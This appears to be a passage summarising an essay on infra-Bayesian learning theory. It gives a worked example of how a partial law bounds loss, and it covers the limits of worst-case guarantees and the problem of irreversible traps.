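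The essay shows how a partial law can help. Suppose one action has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, and each observation of a 1 adds a further loss of 2. The 1s appear exactly in the rounds whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by any square larger than 1. About 61% of rounds are square-free. The class may lack this rule but contain the law "the observation is 0 in every round whose number is a multiple of 4 or 9". Under this law, always taking the zero-loss action gives an average loss of at most 2 × 2/3, or 1.33, per round. A policy that always took the other action while the 1s followed the square-free pattern would have an average loss of 1 + 2 × 0.61, or 2.22, so the guarantee rules it out.

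But the guarantee protects only against losses above the worst case. If things go better for the learner than any of its laws guarantee, it can throw away the extra gain and still meet the bound. In the essay's example, an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns could touch it again after some unexplained good luck. A commenter replied that a natural algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis favoured it. The commenter also proposed a stricter requirement to rule out such behaviour, but then withdrew it as unworkable.

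The theory also doesn't solve the problem of irreversible mistakes. Suppose there are two possible environments. In one, going left on the first move leads to the lowest possible loss in every later round, and going right leads to the highest. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. No policy has low regret in both, so no learner can have a regret guarantee for a class that contains them. The known infra-Bayesian guarantees avoid this by requiring, for example, that the learner can always return to any earlier state. The essay notes that the real world is full of such traps, death being the most obvious, and that classical learning theory has no good account of them either. A learner can't find out by trial and error which first moves are fatal, so anything it knows about them must come from its prior assumptions.
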